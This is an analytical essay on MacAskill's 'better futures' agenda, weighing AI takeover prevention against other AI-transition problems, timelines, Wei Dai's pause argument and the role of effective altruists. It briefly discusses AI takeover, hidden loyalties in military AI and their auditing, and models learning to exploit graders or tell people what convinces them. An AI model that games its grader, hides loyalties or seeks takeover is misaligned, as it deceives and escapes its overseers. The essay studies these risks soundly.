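Whether q is large depends partly on what someone values. A person who thinks value keeps growing in proportion to resources will see a future confined to the solar system as an almost total loss. A person who thinks value levels off once everybody has a good life may put flourishing at 80%. If survival is also 80%, the ratio drops from 36 to 1. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about the ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to allow for uncertainty between such views, but that doesn't remove the disagreement.

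The ratio also depends on how good the best feasible future is. Suppose the average surviving future is worth 10 units and the best feasible one is worth 100, so F is 10%. If the estimate for the best feasible future then rises to 1,000 units, F falls to 1% and the ratio rises from 36 to 396, but a treaty that would have added one unit still adds one unit. The larger ratio means there is more room for improvement, which matters only if someone can achieve some of that improvement.

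Ord told MacAskill that dismissing the other problems requires an extra assumption, such as that AI will solve them if it doesn't take over, or that a near-best future is already likely. RobertM's belief that nearly all futures are either very good or nearly worthless is one such assumption. MacAskill gives reasons for rejecting it, but his 10% figure is still a judgment about societies that nobody has seen.

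Some futures may be worse than nothing, but MacAskill assumes that the average future in which we survive has positive value. Anyone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness, or expects a lot of it, may disagree, and would then have reason to doubt that increasing the chance of survival is good. In draft work, MacAskill gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness and still thinks that improving good futures is generally the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

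### Whether anyone can change them

MacAskill considers this the weakest part of his case. He first argues that flourishing is neglected because people already have strong reasons to fund survival. American officials value a statistical life at about $10 million, so Americans together should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance that everyone in the country dies. There is no such demand for good rules about other star systems.

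The lack of demand makes the work harder as well as more neglected. Alerting people to a danger they would already want to avoid is easier than making them care about something new, and some people will lose out if AI systems get rights. AI rights and space governance also need legislation or treaties, whereas a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic.

MacAskill guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable. If these roughly cancel, his estimate of scale implies that an extra dollar spent on flourishing does about 100 times as much good. But he claims only that flourishing is at least comparable to survival, presumably because he has little confidence in the tractability figure.

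A made-up example shows how neglect and difficulty can cancel. Suppose $1 billion goes to survival and $10 million to flourishing, and that doubling each budget would solve 10% of the survival problem but only 0.1% of the flourishing problem. Another $10 million would then solve about 0.14% of the survival problem or 0.1% of the flourishing problem. With MacAskill's ratio of 36, the money would do about 25 times as much good if spent on flourishing.

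That advantage shrinks as the smaller field grows. Once its budget reached about $360 million, another dollar would do as much good in either field, and the smaller field would have solved only about half a percent of its problem. This would justify making a tiny field much larger, but not moving most people out of safety. The result also depends on the assumption that doubling the flourishing budget would solve 0.1% of the problem. If it solved only 0.001%, money would do more good in survival from the start.

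MacAskill doubts that tractability varies that much. If doubling a typical field's resources solves about 10% of its problem, a field ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve the same share. He thinks nobody has any plan for solving most problems that difficult, and he doesn't count flourishing among them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he accepts that his case depends on concrete actions. He suggests, for example, that several companies supply a country's military AI, so that nobody could capture all of it at once. Such a rule clearly could have some effect, but nobody can yet say how much it would cut q.

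### Whether the two are independent

Multiplying two averages is correct only if takeover risk and the quality of the future are unrelated. In an example from MacAskill, they are related. The world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and 19% flourishing, or badly run, with a 38% risk and 1% flourishing. The averages are still a 20% risk and 10% flourishing.

Of every 20 catastrophes, 19 occur in the badly run world, so preventing one saves a future worth 1.9% on average instead of 10%. Work on survival is then about a fifth as valuable as it first seemed. Eliminating all the risk would add 0.38% to the future's value instead of 2%, and the ratio of 36 would become about 185.

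But a higher risk of takeover might instead go with a better future. MacAskill considers that software might get far more out of each computer chip than it does today. AI would then improve faster, making a takeover more likely, but the same chips could also support a much better future. If his numbers are reversed, so that the risky world has 19% flourishing and the safe one 1%, the average rescued future is worth 18.1% and the ratio falls to about 20. MacAskill thinks the first effect is stronger but calls this debatable. Neither effect overturns his conclusion on these numbers, although either could change the conclusion of someone who started with a ratio near one.

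One project can also affect both risks. Preventing a coup might also lower takeover risk, while giving AI systems rights might raise it. In MacAskill's example, where takeover risk is 90% and q is 50%, raising takeover risk by only 0.2 percentage points cancels the benefit of lowering q by a full point. When takeover risk is 10% and q is 90%, cancelling that benefit takes a nine-point rise. Someone who expects a takeover should therefore examine the side effects of work on AI rights very carefully, and give a lot of credit to any work on the wider agenda that also makes takeover less likely.

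### The Existential Choices debate

EA Forum users had already debated a version of this question from 17 to 23 March 2025. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, asked them whether extra work does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by making futures better if we survive. They placed their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Comments appeared with the commenter's first and latest votes, so readers could see who had changed their mind (Tremlett 2025, *Discussion Thread*). MacAskill, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen and three others also answered questions in a written *Existential Choices Symposium*.

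In the debate question, "our" meant all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Under that definition, an AI that killed everyone might count as a survivor, and one participant put the chance of literal extinction this century far below 1%. Riche, another participant, reported that MacAskill had clarified that the debate compared extinction risks with alignment risks, both of which are existential. So someone who cared only about preventing an AI takeover could vote on either side, depending on whether they thought a takeover would end intelligent life or leave it with bad values. *Best of*, the wrap-up, published the final vote, but that vote can't show how participants would have divided money between preventing takeover and the rest of MacAskill's list.

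The discussion was more informative. A contributor quoted on the Forum's event page, *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), noticed that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better. David Manheim used the same question as the title of a post. Participants raised the problem of tractability months before MacAskill identified it as the point where his argument was most likely to fail.

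One critic thought the Forum shouldn't have held the debate. The critic argued that few projects clearly belong on one side of the question, so settling it would change little. In the critic's view, winning more support for preventing existential risks in general would both make extinction less likely and improve the futures in which people survive. The critic also feared that arguing in public about whether extinction matters most would alienate possible allies. Another participant replied that AI safety has become a very broad field, and that people choosing a career or a grant need to know which of its problems matter more.

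The critic is right about projects such as preventing coups, which someone could support with almost any values of p and q. But a donor choosing between an alignment laboratory and an institute for space law has to decide, at least implicitly, how much each number matters. The Forum's question was too vague to help that donor. A better question would have been how many percentage points a million dollars could cut from each risk.

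## Whether the added problems can be worked on in time

The time available partly determines how many percentage points a million dollars could cut from either risk. A space treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate is too late to help if AI transforms the world in five. So people who agree that the added problems are important can still disagree about whether to start on them.

### How long there might be

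In *Broad timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that forecasts of transformative AI should cover a wide range of dates. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that double the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives within about three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he still gave a median of 2038 but couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving in as little as nine months.

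People known for expecting AGI soon also give wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. Ord reads his forecast as giving a 28% chance that this happens during the current American presidential term and a 24% chance that it happens after January 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters and experts gave later medians, 2047 and 2050, though they used a different definition.

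Ord uses his own work, writing books, as an example. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's forecast it would lose at least half. Either loss is smaller than the differences in value that effective altruists usually claim to find between projects. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

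### The arithmetic for students

Preparation time matters a lot for university groups. In MacAskill's example, a student who joined in 2025 needs three years of preparation and starts work on AI safety in 2028. If AGI arrives around MacAskill's median date, the student can do a few years of useful alignment work. If it arrives sooner, the student can do almost none, and that is when safety most needs extra people. A student who prepares for questions that stay open longer, such as what rights AI systems should have, has more time. MacAskill also expects takeover to be less likely if AGI comes late, which makes the other problems relatively more important. He thinks the argument isn't yet decisive but will get stronger over the next couple of years.

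A student who joins in late 2026 would start work in late 2029. Ord's forecast gives a 10% to 20% chance that this is too late, and if AGI arrives at his median date, the student would have had more than eight years to work on alignment. Kokotajlo's forecast gives at least a 28% chance that it is too late, and at his median date the student would have had a year at most. So the argument from delay is strongest if AGI comes fairly soon. It is weak on long timelines, because the student would also have plenty of time for alignment work, and MacAskill would have to rely on his other point, that takeover is less likely.

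The argument also fits some of the added problems better than others. AI welfare will matter for as long as there are AI systems. But a coup could come before an AI takeover, and some treaties are possible only while nobody knows who will be ahead. Students who want to prevent a coup or help secure such a treaty face the same deadline as alignment researchers, or an earlier one. Three years may also be too optimistic in a field with hardly any mentors.

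### Whether to plan for short or long timelines

Many people in AI safety think they should plan for AGI arriving soon, even if it probably won't, because their work would make the most difference then. MacAskill isn't convinced, because if AGI arrives later, a movement that grows every year will be much bigger and people will know more and so make better decisions. He also thinks very short timelines would be chaotic, making events harder to steer and leaving more ways to spoil the future even if nobody loses control of AI.

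The most detailed reply to Ord's essay disagrees with it and favors work aimed at the near future. The commenter puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and about 50% within five. The commenter thinks near-term work is easier to plan, because less will have changed, and that riskier worlds usually offer more chances to help. Near-term work also tends to remain more useful if AGI comes late than plans for the 2040s would be if it comes in the 2020s. The commenter is most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large part of the work should go to improving futures in which people survive, and that this work has more effect on longer timelines. The commenter doesn't currently accept either claim but is very uncertain.

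Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from MacAskill's organization, tries to work this out. It compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asks how much good a given effort would do in each. The answer differs by problem:

- Work on preventing takeover does the most good if AGI is two to ten years away. Researchers who can start at once should aim at the early end of that range, and funders at the later end, because it takes time to find good uses for large sums.
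- Work on the other problems does the most good if AGI is ten or more years away, mainly because people are then more likely to avoid a takeover.

Forethought also estimates that a future without takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, because a very fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. It considers the 2045 scenario worse than the 2035 one, mostly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence. That last judgment is a weak point, because it is hard to forecast which country will lead in AI two decades from now. One reader called it a major premise with almost no explanation, though the full note gives some reasons, such as China learning to make advanced chips at home.

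Deciding what to work on also requires judging how likely each scenario is. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario and by 1 point in the 2035 one, and a future without takeover is worth 40% more in the 2035 scenario. The work is then worth 1.5 in the 2027 scenario and 1.4 in the 2035 one, which is nearly the same. If the researcher thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, it should get most of their attention.

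The result supports MacAskill's claim that long timelines deserve as much thought as short ones. But it implies that someone confident that AGI will arrive by 2028 has less reason to work on the added problems than someone who shares Ord's forecast.

Ord would like people to specialize, with some working as if AGI were close and others working on projects that take a decade. He thinks governments give too little attention to the possibility that AGI arrives early, while people who already work on the AI transition may give too little to the possibility that it arrives late.

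### Fields that can't yet use many people

A field's absorptive capacity is the number of people and the amount of money it can put to good use now. It depends on things like organizations that are hiring, experienced people who can supervise newcomers, and questions clear enough for them to work on. Most of the added fields have much less absorptive capacity than AI safety, so MacAskill expects most people to wait before moving into them. He compares their situation to that of work on AI takeover or engineered pandemics around 2014.

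The comparison is encouraging about how large a field can become, but less so about how long that takes. If the field of digital minds grew from 50 full-time people, the upper end of Birnbaum's estimate, to 2,000 in ten years, it would grow by about 45% a year and have about 220 people after four years. It would reach 2,000 people before transformative AI arrives on Ord's median forecast, but would still be small on Kokotajlo's.

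Two things could speed up work on the added problems. The new fields have rich donors and existing fellowships to copy, while AI safety researchers in 2014 had few such donors and no such fellowships. MacAskill also expects AI systems to do more of the work as they improve. Once an AI can do a job, an organization can run as many copies as it can pay for without hiring more people. Money would then be much more useful than it is now, provided that the AI does the job well and someone can verify that it does.

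### Wei Dai's case for a long pause

Wei Dai doubts that the added problems can be solved in a few years, however many people join. Solving AI welfare may require a good understanding of consciousness, a notoriously hard problem. AGI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists. Defending people against AI persuasion may require metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good, presumably because the defence depends on distinguishing sound arguments from merely convincing ones. Judging by related subjects such as metaethics, Dai thinks this work could take at least several decades. He concludes that people probably can't reduce all these risks to an acceptable level without pausing AI development for a long time, perhaps decades.

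Dai therefore worries that a new movement could make a pause less likely. People tend to be overconfident about their own ideas, and those whose jobs and status depend on having a good plan for AI welfare will be slow to say that no plan is good enough. He attributes his own self-doubt mostly to his early career in cryptography, where somebody would soon find the flaw in a scheme he had thought secure. Researchers on AI rights or space law don't get that kind of feedback.

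This is a serious worry, but the effect could also go the other way, since people who study a problem closely may be the first to see how far they are from solving it. For example, *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argues that research won't solve problems such as AI welfare and gradual disempowerment within ten years, because comparable philosophical questions have seen very little progress in 300 years. The essayist favours a pause but doubts that one is achievable or would help, partly because most people don't care about AI welfare, so a world that paused might not use the time to work on it.

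In a comment on Ord's essay, the same writer complained of seeing almost no research on how to solve these problems if AGI came soon. Researchers could add a section on this with little effort, and it would meet part of Dai's concern about starting a movement without saying early on that the problems may not be solvable in time. A commenter on the essay thought it too gloomy about the list as a whole, arguing that nobody can measure progress on moral error or the philosophical side of AI welfare, but that the other problems are matters of politics and governance.

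Whether a pause of decades is possible is a separate question. Ord told Wiblin that he would prefer a moratorium, because a pause suggests that development will restart automatically, while society would need a compelling reason to lift a moratorium. He thinks people dismiss verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway for each other's spy planes to see. He suggests that rivals could destroy AI chips in matching numbers. He also accepts that a moratorium might provoke a backlash, or leave many companies waiting just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it ended.

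### What extra time is worth

MacAskill thinks Dai sets the wrong goal. His own question is how much people can improve the odds of a good outcome, rather than whether they can solve a problem or make it acceptable. An audit that finds a hidden loyalty in a military AI system makes a coup less likely, even if nobody works out how to distribute power after AGI. MacAskill also favours slowing AI development, and in particular pausing when AI reaches roughly human level.

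He disagrees with Dai about how long a pause needs to be. He considers the length of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly through better software without needing more chips. He thinks the value of lengthening it is at least as concave as a logarithm, so each extra month adds less than the one before. With a logarithm, every doubling adds the same value, so going from six months to a year adds as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. He expects real returns to diminish even faster, because most research works that way, nobody can do better than solving a problem completely, and even a short delay stops people being taken by surprise.

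Dai replied that his worry about the movement doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, but he also gave reasons why long pauses might be worth more than MacAskill thinks. One uses the function

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

Let f(x) be the chance that people have solved a given problem after x years of pause. This chance starts at one half, and the chance of failure halves every ten years. If people must solve four such problems and the outcomes are independent, the chance of success is f(x)⁴.

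| Years of pause | One problem, f | Gain from the last decade | All four, f⁴ | Gain from the last decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | | 0.06 | |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

The second decade is worth half as much as the first if there is one problem, but slightly more than the first if there are four, because a better chance on each problem matters more when the others are also likely to go well. Returns eventually diminish. In Dai's example an extra year is worth most at ten years, and with eight problems the peak would come at twenty.

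When success depends on solving several problems, working on only one is worth little unless the others are likely to be solved too. If three of four problems each have a 50% chance of being solved, raising the fourth from 50% to 60% adds about one percentage point to the chance of solving all four. If the other three are at 90%, the same improvement adds about seven points. This favours measures that help with every problem at once, of which a pause is the most obvious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends measures that improve decision-making across many areas, along with a few targeted ones that look good in almost any future.

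MacAskill could answer that failing at one problem might not destroy all of the future's value. If each problem accounts for a quarter of that value, the expected value is f, and the second decade is again worth half the first. But in *Better Futures* he treats the losses as multiplying, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that returns to time diminish quickly from the start.

The speed of progress matters even more than the number of problems. Dai's curve for a single problem already differs from a logarithm, on which each doubling of the time available would add the same amount. Going from six months to a year raises the chance of success by 0.016, while going from ten years to twenty raises it by 0.125, nearly eight times as much, because he assumes it takes ten years to halve the chance of failure. If AI makes research ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect when they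 talk about a century of progress in a decade, halving takes one year. Even with four problems, going from six months to a year then adds 0.14, and going from ten years to twenty adds only 0.002.

So the two men could accept each other's mathematics and still disagree. If only people can make progress on consciousness or political power, the work will take decades, and a six-month pause would hardly help. If AI can do most of the work, a short pause at the right moment could help nearly as much as a long one.

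Dai's other two reasons assume that people do the thinking. During a long pause, biotechnology might produce more intelligent people, and each generation of them could speed up the work. Humanity might also need a certain amount of wisdom to make a good decision about AI, in which case the last bit of time before it reached that level would be extremely valuable.

### Leaving the questions to AI

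MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving every problem to superintelligence, since some problems will arrive before it can help, but they also want good AI advice to be available as early as possible and leaders to use it. In his reply to Dai, MacAskill suggested training AI specifically for these problems so that it starts making progress on them months earlier. He also suggested building the systems needed to direct AI at the problems, and setting up government so that the most important decision-makers care about the results.

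Dai fears this could backfire badly. People currently have only their own judgment to assess progress on these problems. If developers reward an AI for answers that people find convincing, it may be easier for the AI to learn what convinces them than to find out what is true. Dai compares this to a familiar training problem in which a language model graded by another learns to exploit its grader. Nobody can check a theory of consciousness step by step, as a mathematician checks a proof. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* makes the same point by noting that experts can tell that Kant is a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but may not be able to tell whether he is better than Hume. The essay also predicts that AI will be better at AI research than at philosophy, so that by default the intelligence explosion will come first.

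The best argument on the other side is that the alternative to AI advice may be hurried decisions by ordinary politicians and executives, rather than decades of thought by wise people. Another commenter on the memo sketched a position on which these politicians and executives will be in charge during the crucial months, and AI systems already reason about ethics better than most of them. Someone who holds this view can agree that AI makes mistakes and still prefer its mistakes to theirs. Dai answered that different people might get different answers from AI, and wondered what Grok, the AI made by Elon Musk's company, tells Musk about philosophy.

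Dai said that if there were no pause, he would want AI that is good at grand strategy, perhaps even more than AI that is good at philosophy, because people are terrible at both. He also thought AI might speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science, which has to wait for experiments. But without experiments, answers in philosophy and strategy are very hard to check.

Dai's worry therefore applies much more to some of the added problems than to others. Researchers can plant a hidden loyalty in a model and see whether an AI auditor finds it, so they can measure whether AI is helping to prevent coups. They have no such test for whether an AI system is suffering. Handing questions like that to AI would take far more trust, and Dai thinks they are also the questions people need the most time for.

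## Whether effective altruists are especially suited to this work

Even if people can make progress on the added problems in time, effective altruists may not be the right people to do it. MacAskill thinks they are, and in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* he calls these fields unusually "EA-weighted", meaning that they benefit particularly from an EA way of thinking. But even if effective altruists are good at this work, whether they should move into it also depends on what they would otherwise have done.

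### Being better and giving up less

Someone has an absolute advantage at a task if they do it better than other people. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less by doing it. Suppose an EA-minded researcher and a typical machine-learning researcher could each spend a year on alignment or on AI rights, and produce these (invented) amounts of good:

| Researcher | Alignment | AI rights | Alignment lost per unit of AI rights |
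|---|---|---|---|
| EA-minded | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Typical machine-learning researcher | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The EA-minded researcher is better at both jobs but has a comparative advantage only in AI rights. If one researcher works in each field, the total is 14 units when the EA-minded researcher works on AI rights and 11 when the other researcher does.

But if both of them work on alignment, they produce 16 units. Comparative advantage determines who should work on AI rights if somebody does, not whether anybody should. With these numbers, moving the EA-minded researcher to AI rights does more good only if a unit of AI rights work is worth more than 1.25 units of alignment. MacAskill can argue that it is, because so few people work on AI rights. His case is easier to make if another typical machine-learning researcher, who would otherwise have done nothing useful, fills the vacant alignment job.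 Alignment then loses only 4 units, so a unit of AI rights work only has to be worth more than half a unit of alignment.

The EA-minded researcher might also lack a comparative advantage in AI rights over people outside machine learning. A law professor, for example, might produce 6 units of work on AI rights and none on alignment. The professor is worse at AI rights work than the EA-minded researcher but gives up no alignment work to do it, and so has the comparative advantage.

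### Koehler's argument

Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, makes the most careful case that EA produces the right people. She argues that nobody has a method for making AGI go well that could be scaled up just by adding people and money. She compares the effort to a startup that is still testing its products, and so thinks the people in it have to keep asking what helps. She concedes that plans are taking shape in some areas, such as controls on chips, but thinks people are still largely "feeling around in the dark".

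Koehler also thinks the work needs people who reason openly about right and wrong. Common sense offers little guidance on what rights AI systems should have, or whether it would be good for the US to win a race to AGI. AI is full of money, hype and politics, and a moral community can help its members resist these by rewarding them for doing the right thing. She considers the objection that people can behave well without talking about morality. She answers that this is much easier in familiar situations, where earlier moral reasoning has already shaped people's instincts, and a world transformed by AI wouldn't be familiar.

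She thinks EA has both qualities. Its goal is so abstract that its methods and projects are always open to revision, and it has produced new moral ideas such as earning to give, longtermism and concern for invertebrates. She compares EA with the rationalists, with the part of the AI safety field outside both movements, and with the School for Moral Ambition, a newer movement that the writer Rutger Bregman helped start.

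| Community | Flexible | Openly moral | Produces new moral ideas | Focused on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rationalists | Yes | Less so, since they aim mainly at better reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety field | Doubtful | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes, but mainly on misalignment and misuse |
| School for Moral Ambition | Perhaps | Yes | Not yet | No |

Koehler warns that she doesn't know the other communities deeply. Her most useful observation is that the AI safety community is uneasy with questions such as whether AI systems should get rights that might conflict with human welfare. Much of the field exists to keep people in control of AI, so it isn't the natural place to ask when that control would be wrong.

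The comparison is less impressive as a ranking because Koehler scores the other movements on qualities that EA has always tried to have. Adding a column for legal expertise or experience of getting laws passed would change the result. Most of the added fields lack organizations, and a column for starting them might change it too. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, longtermist EA and the rationalist community generally reward rigour, moral scruples and brilliant solitary work more than building companies and coordinating people. That would be a serious weakness in a new field, though the Charity Entrepreneurship programme shows that other parts of EA can produce founders.

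It is also unclear whether EA gives people these qualities or attracts people who already have them. An anonymous commenter on Koehler's draft thought EA does a lot of good by attracting people who like such ideas, connecting them and helping them learn quickly, but that teaching the concepts to anyone else achieves little. If that is right, another movement could recruit the same people with a different message.

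### Traits and incentives

MacAskill's memo lists the traits he has in mind, including ethical seriousness, a strong desire to find the truth, scope sensitivity, ambition, a broadly cosmopolitan outlook and a willingness to make personal sacrifices. He also mentions "high-decoupling", which means judging an argument separately from its associations. He told Wiblin that he wants nerdy, careful people who aren't pushing a partisan ideology.

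MacAskill's argument about incentives relies mostly on effective altruists' willingness to make sacrifices. The best-paid safety jobs attract altruists and non-altruists alike, while campaigning pays little and a field like AI rights has hardly any jobs. A talented machine-learning researcher might be able to do this work but never consider it. Effective altruists' advantage would then come more from motivation than ability. MacAskill's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up a large part of his family's wealth to speak freely.

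One person's sacrifice doesn't show how most effective altruists behave when someone offers them a lot of money. Noah Birnbaum, replying to Koehler, suggested a broader test based on whether someone was an effective altruist for a while and changed causes when the arguments changed. Such a person probably didn't go into AI safety for status or power. But this signal is weaker now that AI safety is less obscure, because an ambitious student can join an EA group as a step towards a job at an AI company.

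Incentives could also change in the added fields. Companies already hire people to shape their models' character. If they begin to pay as much for this work as for alignment, the argument from incentives will no longer apply to it.

### Caleb Parikh's list

MacAskill claimed that effective altruists outperform other researchers even within AI safety. Many of his own examples were confidential, so he quoted Caleb Parikh's comment on Koehler's memo. Parikh named 13 people with influence over whether AGI goes well, including Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. All 13 had written on the EA Forum, and Parikh considered them at least close to EA. He thinks the vast majority of people doing the best work in AI safety have roughly EA values. Eli Rose, who funds both AI safety and EA community-building at Open Philanthropy, agreed that effective altruists in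 the field are still "person-for-person outperforming", for example in starting new research agendas.

Parikh was more cautious than the passage quoted in the memo suggests. He said there was definitely some selection bias, since he knows a lot of effective altruists, but MacAskill didn't quote that sentence. Parikh also said that the people on his list have partly conflicting plans, so they can't all be doing the best work. He conceded that EA may have lost its ability to attract such people, and that some effective altruists are making the risk from AI much worse.

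Parikh's criterion is also loose. Wei Dai writes on the EA Forum but doesn't call himself an effective altruist. Parikh says labels don't matter, because he is talking about values that are common in EA and rare elsewhere. That is reasonable, but it leaves him to judge both whose work is excellent and who has EA values, and people may be quick to see their own values in someone whose work they admire.

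The commenter titotal objected that the people who shape AGI most are building models at the leading companies, and that many of them don't have EA values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has publicly split with the movement. Parikh replied that he meant people whose influence is good. David T, another commenter, pointed out that this makes the claim depend on what counts as good work. If good work means research at small institutes that effective altruists fund and urge each other to join, nearly everyone doing it will share EA's values. He suspected that few effective altruists study cultural bias in AI or its effect on jobs, but Parikh probably wouldn't count that work among the best.

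Even a perfect list of the best people would show little unless we also knew who else is in the field. Suppose 70% of the most influential people are EA-minded. If 70% of the whole field is also EA-minded, effective altruists are no more likely than others to become influential. If only 40% of the field is EA-minded, they are three and a half times as likely as others. Parikh doesn't give the share for the whole field, which may be high because for years most newcomers to AI safety arrived through EA or the rationalist community.

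*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes two surveys, from 2020 and 2023, that asked low hundreds of people what had influenced their careers. The respondents were doing impactful work on global catastrophic risks or were relatively likely to do so. Their answers can show how people found the field, but not whether those who came through EA do better work than those who didn't.

It would be more informative to compare the work of people who entered AI safety in the same year, some through EA and some not, using reviewers who don't know who came through EA. Nobody seems to have done this. In another anonymous comment on Koehler's draft, someone claimed that many of the most exciting people in the field kept coming through EA even after other routes had opened. This is relevant evidence, but it came from a meeting of people who run EA organizations.

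### The cost of moving people who are good at safety

Most of the people on Parikh's list work on technical safety, so if he is right, safety loses a lot when an effective altruist leaves it. Suppose the EA-minded researcher in the earlier example produces 20 units of alignment work instead of 10. Producing a unit of AI rights work then means giving up 2.5 units of alignment work instead of 1.25. The researcher still has a comparative advantage over the machine-learning researcher in AI rights work, and would keep it until their alignment output reached 48. But each unit of AI rights work must now be worth twice as much to justify the move. MacAskill's argument therefore requires effective altruists to outperform others by a wider margin in the new fields than in safety, and praise for their safety work is not evidence that they do.

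Effective altruists may also have a similar advantage in AI safety and in other work on the AGI transition, because the same habits help in both. MacAskill gives information security and AI control as examples of important safety work that somebody had to notice was missing. AI control means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. A commenter on his memo, spra, thinks the field still needs this habit. For example, Google DeepMind and Anthropic put a lot of money into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, despite serious doubts about whether it will do much to prevent a catastrophe. According to spra, many people compare causes until they reach AI safety and then stop.

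MacAskill could answer that a person who notices gaps matters more in a field of 50 people than in one of several thousand, where somebody else will probably notice them soon. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it. AI rights and AI safety also don't have to compete for a fixed number of people. Ryan Greenblatt, who is on Parikh's list, thinks the movement invests far too little in building a longtermist community, as distinct from an AI safety one. If more of that work produced more people like those on the list, some could work on AI rights without taking anyone away from safety.

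### People who were already there

Some of the added problems already have experts. Benjamin M., a commenter on the memo, wrote that AI ethicists and others outside EA had been thinking about some of these issues, particularly AI and democracy, and that effective altruists didn't invent the ideas from scratch. Most of these experts would never have worked on alignment, so, like the law professor, they can work on these problems without taking time away from it.

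This objection is strong for work on democracy and the effects of AI persuasion. It is weaker for work on secret loyalties in military AI or the ownership of distant star systems, because few academics study these topics. Where experts exist, effective altruists might do more good by funding them or bringing them unusual questions than by trying to replace them.

### The outlook newcomers would bring

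Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment and a few of the other added problems, worries that effective altruists would bring their utilitarian habits to the work. He thinks other concepts may work better for questions such as what identity means for an AI system. If most newcomers share the same assumptions, they could distort a small field's discussions even if each of them is reasonable and wants the truth. He said he probably wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in these areas if all the new people leaned toward consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results.

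This matters because MacAskill wants these fields to grow by much more than that. It is a better argument for mixed recruitment than for keeping effective altruists out. A group studying AI rights could hire people from several ethical traditions, which is far easier with ten members than with a thousand.

Wei Dai is sceptical of the impartial altruism that Singer defends, and thinks EA attracts people who are too sure it is right. He exempts MacAskill, who talks openly about his doubts. Dai accepts that such certainty may be harmless or even helpful in many causes, but thinks it could be a problem where progress depends on good philosophical judgment. He also worries that making EA the hub for this work would suggest that only very altruistic people have reason to care about it.

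Dai offers no evidence that effective altruists are worse philosophers, and people can give away a tenth of their income while doubting that morality requires it. He also doesn't think overconfidence is peculiar to EA, and in *Wei Dai's Shortform* he recalls repeatedly accusing Yudkowsky and all of academic philosophy of it. If he is right about all of them, leaving the work to philosophers wouldn't help, and his objection becomes another argument for taking more time. Still, people who are sure of their moral views are probably more willing to change careers for them, so a movement built on career changes is likely to attract them.

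MacAskill replied that he doesn't want EA to be the only hub. He would like many groups to work on these issues, but almost nobody does now, so the choice is between some work by effective altruists and very little work. He asked whether it was good or bad that effective altruists and rationalists did almost all the early work on alignment.

This reply holds even if effective altruists have no comparative advantage, as long as they do more good than harm in these fields and don't discourage others from joining. The early history of alignment mostly supports him, since the field later attracted thousands of people from elsewhere, though it has kept some of its early insularity.

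### Training people for AI companies

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks EA's work on AI safety has become "a talent program for Anthropic". She used to love the movement for being willing to do what was right even when that was scrappy and unglamorous. She thinks 80,000 Hours has since taught young effective altruists that the answer is a high-powered job at an AI company, and that recruiting more effective altruists wouldn't teach anyone to think flexibly. In *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, Gooen described a related impression of Open Philanthropy, that it would give an EA group $20,000 if it expected more than that in value from members who would soon take jobs at certain companies.

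Ben West replied to Elmore that he, too, is often annoyed when effective altruists choose the pay and status of AI companies over projects he thinks would do more good. But in his experience, effective altruists still do a very large share of the unglamorous work. He guessed that they usually make up less than 25% of the companies' trust and safety teams, which deal with product misuse, but had made up over 80% of the people on the scrappiest safety projects he had worked on.

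West and Elmore could both be right, because West's figures describe who does the unglamorous work, while Elmore is complaining about where most effective altruists end up. Suppose the companies' teams have 1,000 people, 20% of them effective altruists, and the scrappy projects have 100 people, 80% of them effective altruists. Most of the people on the scrappy projects would then be effective altruists, but 200 effective altruists would work for the companies and only 80 on the projects.

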